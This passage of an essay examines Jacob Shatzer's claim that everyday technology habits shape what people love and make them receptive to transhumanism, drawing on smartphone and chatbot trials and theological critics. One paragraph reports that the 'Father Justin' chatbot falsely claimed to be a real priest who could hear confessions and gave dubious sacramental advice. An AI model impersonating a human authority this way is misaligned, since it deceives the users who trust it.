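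None of these studies measured what people love; the closest measure is how they spent their time. Within two weeks of having mobile internet blocked, participants in the trial by Castelo and colleagues were spending more time on activities such as seeing people in person, exercising and being in nature, though nobody had told them to. So quick a change would be surprising if years of phone use had taught them to love something else. The phone seems instead to have taken up time that they still wanted to spend in other ways. Castelo and colleagues also note that half of American smartphone users, and more than four in five of those under 30, worry that they use their phones too much, which suggests that they have not wholly come to love the habit.

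Shatzer could reply that the volunteers had already agreed to go without mobile internet, so they may have been the people whom phones had changed least. When the first group got its mobile internet back, its average screen time rose to 265 minutes a day, which was still below where it had started but reversed most of the reduction. He could also argue that a love is not very strong if people act on it only when software blocks the alternative.

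The trial also complicates the idea of a liturgy of control. Participants reported more self-control when their mobile internet was blocked, which fits Shatzer's suspicion that phones give people only a feeling of being in charge. But self-control is different from the mastery over the world that Conyers criticizes, and Bombaro's review of Shatzer recommends it as part of a Christian response. The researchers did not ask whether participants had become less eager to control other people or their own bodies, so the trial cannot show whether phones train that desire.

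### Counter-practices instead of abstinence

If repeated practices train what people love, giving one up is not enough. A person who stops scrolling may spend the evening watching television instead. On Smith's theory, they need another practice that trains a better love. Shatzer therefore quotes Alter's advice to confine addictive technology to one corner of life while "courting good habits".

Some evidence counts against insisting on abstinence. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which some participants gave up their smartphones, some used them for an hour less each day, and some carried on as usual. Both changes improved life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. Participants estimated their own phone use, which people do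 badly, so the hour is approximate.

Shatzer's model for living with technology is an Anabaptist communitarian business that grew wary of email. Email made the business more efficient, and its members could see that something had gone wrong only because they cared about more than efficiency. Shatzer says that Amish and Mennonite communities do not oppose technology as such but refuse to let its logic determine its purpose. The Gospel Coalition's review of his book similarly reports his view that human flourishing is often neither convenient nor efficient.

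The business also had an advantage over most phone users because its members could decide together. An employee who gave up email on their own would have missed messages. In McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, Adrian Ward, who worked on the trial of blocked phones, suggests a similar approach for ordinary workplaces, where employers could offer apps that limit mobile internet and let staff vote on whether to use them.

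Shatzer's remedies become more domestic in the later chapters. According to Kimmel's review, he pairs each technology with biblical themes, "counterpractices" and an image. Shatzer argues in the chapter on smartphones that they make virtual experience seem normal and even preferable to meeting face to face. The Bob on Books review gives the fullest list of his recommendations. He counters virtual experience with the body, the Christian belief that God took on human flesh, and the figure of the storyteller. He recommends gardening, homemaking, hospitality and love of actual neighbours in response to the loss of place. Because people can become attached to robots and virtual "friends", he offers the Lord's Supper and the figure of the real friend. Another chapter covers online identity.

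The book ends with small steps, beginning with shared meals. These combine the other remedies, because people who eat together are physically present in a particular place, with others they cannot scroll past, and they usually tell stories. Most households already have this ritual, so Shatzer only has to persuade them to protect it.

After listing these practices, the reviewer at Bob on Books asks, "Are these enough?" They may improve wellbeing a good deal, since Castelo and colleagues found signs that time spent offline explained part of the improvement in their trial. But their participants turned to those activities after losing internet access, which suggests that people may need to limit their phone use to make room for such practices. Whether meals and gardens change what people love is as uncertain as whether phones do, since the students who shared the communion table still went to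 dangerous parties afterwards.

Linares and Sellier think families may not need to ban switched-off phones from the dinner table, and the failed replications support this view. But the others at the table will probably mind if somebody keeps answering a phone.

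## From redesigning the body to thinking about AI

Shatzer's argument depends on everyday habits making people more open to transhumanism, and his 2019 essay for The Gospel Coalition explains how they might. He discusses morphological freedom, augmented reality and mind uploading, each a step further from the ordinary human body, and matches each with something people already do. His 2021 article on AI suggests a fourth pairing, between talking to named assistants and treating machines as persons. The 2019 essay cites no survey or experiment showing that people who do more of these things become readier to accept enhancement, so readers have to judge whether each habit could plausibly cause the attitude or merely resembles it.

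### Avatars and morphological freedom

Morphological freedom is the claimed right to modify one's own body as one wishes. Shatzer summarizes an argument for it from the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who starts from the premise that everyone has a right to live and to seek happiness. Sandberg argues that only the individual can determine what happiness is, and that both survival and happiness require freedom, so people have a right to change their bodies. Shatzer rejects this account of happiness because he believes people find happiness in God. A secular reader could accept the account and still doubt the conclusion, since a right to freedom might cover many changes to the body but not all of them.

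Shatzer compares redesigning the body to choosing an avatar, as newcomers to the virtual world Second Life do, or curating a profile. From there, he writes, "it isn't much of a stretch" to think people may modify their physical bodies in any way they see fit. But people can undo a change to an avatar in seconds, whereas surgery hurts and may be permanent. Someone who gives an avatar wings might start to resent having none, or might be quite satisfied with wings on a screen. Shatzer gives no reason to expect the resentment, so he shows that changing an avatar resembles changing a body, but not that it makes people want to change their bodies, though it might.

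### Smart glasses and the "hybronaut"

Augmented reality adds to or filters what a person perceives. The artist and researcher Laura Beloff calls someone who lives in it a "hybronaut", with devices in or on the body that change how they deal with their surroundings. Shatzer's examples range from smart glasses to monkeys that move a robotic arm through chips in their brains.

Smart glasses are already a simple form of augmented reality, so the link here is more than a resemblance. Shatzer also predicts that playing virtual reality games will make people "more interested in and open to" augmented reality in everyday life, which researchers could test. The prediction is plausible, but confirming it would show only that users of one removable device will try another. People can take off their glasses at night, so their willingness to wear them is little evidence that they would have a chip implanted.

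His best example is the "reality filter". One writer he quotes imagines software that would remove advertisements and other annoyances from a person's view of the street, much as a mail program sorts messages. Shatzer worries that people would use it to avoid seeing neighbours they ought to love and serve. Someone who has muted a cousin online has already practised this, and might welcome glasses that hid the people sleeping outside the station. The purpose would be the same, so the habit could carry over more easily than it could from an avatar to surgery. This explanation is plausible, but Shatzer offers no evidence that the habit does carry over.

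### Personal data and mind uploading

On mind uploading, Shatzer cites the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, who describes a "mindfile" of a person's thoughts, memories, feelings and opinions. Software would run the file as a "mindclone", a digital twin of the person. In Rothblatt's view, people add to the file every time they post on social media.

If Rothblatt is right, posting helps to cause uploading by supplying the raw material. For Shatzer's argument to work, though, people who post must come to think of themselves as data. In the 2021 article, Shatzer warns that people will be sold information about themselves as though it showed who they "really are". A runner who wakes up rested, sees a poor sleep score on his watch and decides he must be tired has begun to make this mistake. But people may learn the opposite from managing a profile. The father who cropped the laundry out of his dinner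 photograph knows how much the picture omits. The habit that Shatzer pairs with morphological freedom therefore partly undermines the pairing, and posting is linked to wanting to be uploaded mostly by resemblance.

Shatzer, citing the philosopher Susan Schneider, says mind uploading also faces a "reduplication problem". Suppose a machine scans Ana's brain without harming it and starts up a copy that remembers her childhood. Ana is still alive, and she and the copy can lead different lives, so they are two individuals and the copy is not Ana. Now suppose the scan destroys her brain. The copy is exactly what it would have been if she had survived, so it is hard to see how her death could make the copy Ana. Someone who thinks survival requires only the right pattern of information can resist this conclusion, but then has to accept that one person may have two equally good successors.

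Shatzer asks whether uploading would result in two persons or a clone, and leaves the question open. The problem counts against uploading as a way to escape death. It would not matter to someone who only wanted to leave a copy for their family, and people can still think of themselves as data despite it.

### Named assistants and machines as persons

Shatzer opens the 2021 article by noting that digital assistants have names, that robots keep elderly people company, and that people delight in how "intelligent" their devices are. He thinks such talk affects what people believe a human being is. This point is more about AI than transhumanism, and he pictures the two as overlapping circles.

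Naming by itself is weak evidence, since sailors name boats without taking them for persons. People can also be persuaded of machine rights by argument, without any habit of using smart speakers. Schneider argues that if there is any reason to think an AI is conscious, people should give it the rights they give other sentient beings, and should therefore be careful about building such systems. Conversation is more likely than naming to make people take machines for persons, and chatbots have made it possible to study its effects.

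### Whether habits or ideas come first

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, a formal letter on human dignity and AI released in May 2026, gives a different account of how transhumanism spreads. Campos (2026) transcribes the three relevant paragraphs and presents Shatzer's book alongside them in *Transumanismo*, a column for the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo.

In paragraph 115, Leo describes transhumanism and posthumanism as an ideological background in some centres of technological power. He says simplified versions reach the public through the media and social networks, where they shape the shared imagination and make people enthusiastic about new technologies. In paragraph 116, he compares the movements to an archipelago because they are separate but share the assumptions that technology is central and that people can overcome the limits of the human condition. He grants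 that much of this is speculative but thinks it matters because what people imagine guides their social, economic and political choices.

Leo thinks ideas come first and make people want the technology, while Shatzer thinks using the technology makes people receptive to the ideas. Both could be true, and each process could strengthen the other, but they lead to different predictions. If Leo is right, people who take in a lot of futurist media should warm to enhancement even if they own few devices. If Shatzer is right, heavy device users should warm to it even if they have never come across a transhumanist idea. A survey that measured both kinds of exposure could begin to separate the two effects.

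Leo also says more than Shatzer about who holds the ideas and who might suffer from them. Shatzer's essay is mostly about what happens to the user. In paragraph 117, Leo places the problem in the vision behind technology, not in its use. If people treat human beings as material to improve or surpass, he argues, they will find it easier to regard some as less useful or less worthy, and the weakest may suffer for the supposed improvement of the species.

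### Fluid humans and "intelligent" machines

In a 2021 article, Shatzer argues that people inconsistently treat human nature as fluid, something each person may define, while describing machines with "static human traits" such as intelligence. He thinks "techno-utopians" need a fixed definition of intelligence to say that machines have it, but resist any fixed definition of a human being because they hope to surpass it.

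This is less of a contradiction than Shatzer suggests. A transhumanist can define intelligence precisely and still want people to have more of it, just as an athlete can want to jump further every year and still need the metre to stay the same length.

The writer Ysabel Johnson, whom Shatzer quotes, makes a stronger case. Johnson says transhumanists see humanity as "a formless work in progress" but also as naturally directed toward control and progress. If nothing about human beings is fixed, their desire for control can be changed just as their eyesight can, so it can't serve as the standard for deciding which changes are improvements. A transhumanist may reply that individuals can set their own standards. But then an improvement is whatever a person wants, and Shatzer's main argument is that devices have been shaping what people want.

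Shatzer also sees a danger in reducing persons to data or to their work. His AI examples are mostly systems that do one job, such as a smart thermostat, a robot vacuum, or software that might let Amazon ship goods before customers order them. The most serious example is a program that learns from past criminal cases and estimates whether a defendant will offend again. Such a program may repeat racial bias in the records, and nobody can properly challenge its estimate without seeing how it was reached. When such a program is used, other people reduce the defendant to data, regardless of the defendant's own habits with technology.

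### The covenant test

Shatzer ends the article with a test for whether something is a person: "Can it make or break a covenant with God?" In the Bible, a covenant is a binding relationship that God establishes, with promises and often obligations. Shatzer prefers this test to a list of abilities because he expects AI to reproduce many of the abilities on any such list. The test also fits what he took from Conyers, because it defines a person as someone who can answer or refuse God's call.

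Taken literally, it excludes infants, who cannot make or break an agreement. One reply is that God includes them anyway, as when he tells Abraham in Genesis 17 to circumcise boys at eight days old. But being included cannot be enough to make something a person, because in Genesis 9 God also makes a covenant with every living creature that left the ark, and presumably Shatzer does not think cattle are persons. Another reply is that infants will normally grow up to make and keep promises, but some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will.

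Shatzer would surely count both the infant and the disabled adult as persons, because he says that God gives personhood and people "can only acknowledge" it. Read most charitably, his test applies to kinds of being rather than to individuals. He quotes the theologian Michael Horton, who says human beings are "uniquely suited" among creatures to be God's covenant partners, and infants and disabled adults are fully human. But on this reading, passing the test depends mostly on being human, so it gives little help with a heavily modified descendant whose humanity is in dispute, which is one of the cases Shatzer wanted it for.

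Chatbots can already profess faith. Christianity Today reports that the Catholic Answers website introduced "Father Justin", a chatbot meant to answer people's questions about doctrine. It claimed to be a real priest who could hear confessions, and it said a baby could be baptized with Gatorade in an emergency. After complaints, Catholic Answers renamed it "Justin" and presented it as a lay theologian.

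Shatzer anticipated something like this, writing that an AI might repeat words that sound like praise, but only a person can "give and live by" the apostle Thomas's confession, "My Lord and My God." This test excludes Father Justin, but it would be harder to apply to an AI agent that acted on its professed beliefs for months, perhaps more consistently than many churchgoers do. Shatzer could say that God has not called the agent, but no observation of its behaviour could confirm that. His test therefore expresses what a Christian may already believe about machines and can't settle the matter for anyone else. It also doesn't address Schneider's concern, because a dog can suffer without being able to enter a covenant, and a conscious machine might too.

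### What chatbots change

Shatzer's 2021 article appeared before ChatGPT. He has addressed AI since then. William Carey University's *AI, Technology, and the Christian Worldview with Dr. Jacob Shatzer* (2023) announced a talk on the challenges AI poses for Christians. But the articles Union University lists for him include none on AI after 2021.

Unlike a thermostat, which controls the heating, a chatbot will discuss a divorce or help write a sermon. It can take part in the conversations through which people usually get to know each other, so Shatzer's fourth pairing is much more serious now than when he wrote about assistants with names.

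In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 participants. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

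On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues cannot tell whether it caused either change. They mention holidays and the seasons as other possible causes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it than people who used it less, even after accounting for differences at the start. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it. A marriage that got worse during the month, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

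People whom the researchers assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavier users, dependence rose most steeply in the group assigned impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. This suggests people can become dependent on a chatbot without treating it as a confidant, which is closer to Shatzer's worry about people who look for a technical solution to everything than to his worry about false friends.

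*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes another trial, which did have a comparison group. Researchers assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming four weeks after the trial. This counts against the idea that talking machines form unusually strong habits, at least over a few weeks.

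Longer use may have different effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, another companion service, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts. They did not assign anyone to use the service, so the result may partly reflect the kind of person who keeps using it.

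The Replika trial also bears on whether people come to see machines as persons. Participants with a stronger desire for social connection were more likely to attribute human qualities to the chatbot, and those who did so reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. So wanting company may lead people to see the machine as humanlike, whereas Shatzer's argument depends on the habit of talking to it having that effect. Most likely the desire and the habit encourage each other.

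Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who became emotionally dependent on Replika often felt that it had needs they had to meet. Conyers's account of distraction fits these users better than the idea of a liturgy of control. They feel answerable to the chatbot rather than in control of it, and they give it the attention they owe to someone else.

### Objections about human nature and enhancement

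The critic at the Patheos blog Digital Wisdom who objected to Shatzer's treatment of technology's makers also says that Shatzer assumes a "static definition or ideal of human nature". The critic argues that natural selection still shapes human beings, but that selection driven by human culture now matters more. The critic also quotes the first letter of John: "what we will be has not yet been revealed."

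Shatzer can accept all of this. People change, but this does not show that every change somebody chooses is good, and Christians have usually taken John's words as a promise about what God will do. The covenant test even helps him, because a relationship with God could survive much biological change. But he then has a difficulty, because he should define persons by their relationship to God to answer this critic, yet he seems to need a shared human nature to count infants and people with severe disabilities as persons.

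Christian transhumanists accept much of Shatzer's theology but draw the opposite conclusion. The Christian Transhumanist Association's statement of belief, which Shatzer reprints, says God's mission includes renewing creation and humanity. It calls Christians to work against "illness, hunger, oppression, injustice, and death", and describes science and technology as a natural result of being made in God's image. Some members believe God is still creating, and they call human beings "co-creators" with God.

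Shatzer relies mainly on the scholar Jeffrey Bishop for his answer. Bishop argues that talk of co-creation disguises a purely instrumental view of bodies as clay for people to mould. This is unfair to the statement as a whole, though it may be true of some enhancement projects. Shatzer has no objection to fighting illness or hunger, and the statement places technology under the commands to love God and neighbour. The main disagreement is over whether God has asked people to defeat death with their own tools or to wait for resurrection.

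Shatzer's theory of habit supports a better reply to Christian transhumanists than Bishop's. They hope to influence the movement by joining its conversations. But if practices shape the people who take part in them, the movement will also influence them, and they may change more than it does.

The theologian Tobias Tanton uses the theory of habit to argue against a simple rejection of enhancement. In *Extending the Transhuman Person*, Tanton (2025) starts from the view that thinking depends heavily on aids outside the brain. He defines an enhancement as anything that makes a capacity possible or increases it. He describes a US Navy flight suit that uses puffs of air to tell its wearer which way a helicopter is tilting, so that even a beginner can hold it steady. If a brain implant could teach the same skill, Tanton sees no reason to call the implant an enhancement but not the suit.

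Tanton then applies this to religion. Prayer beads keep a worshipper's place in a long prayer, which frees their attention. Moving in time with others, as congregations often do, creates social bonds faster than exchanging life stories. Tanton concludes that religious practices can be enhancements and that theologians who oppose all enhancement already take part in it. He cites Smith, whom Shatzer also relies on, for the claim that these practices shape people.

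Under Tanton's definition, the Lord's Supper and the shared meals that Shatzer recommends could also count as enhancements, which makes enhancement harder to distinguish from formation. But the definition is so broad that it would also cover a shopping list. Tanton separates the descriptive claim that people have always enhanced themselves from the transhumanist claim that they should go further. He thinks the usual theological criticisms of the transhumanist claim still hold.

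Shatzer can therefore keep his main objection, which is about what a practice teaches people to love. But he would have to stop relying on the distinction between therapy and enhancement, which Tanton thinks is only a matter of degree, and judge a brain implant the same way he judges a phone. He might then accept an implant that helped a shy man join in at church but object to a prayer app that taught the man to measure his devotion by a daily score.
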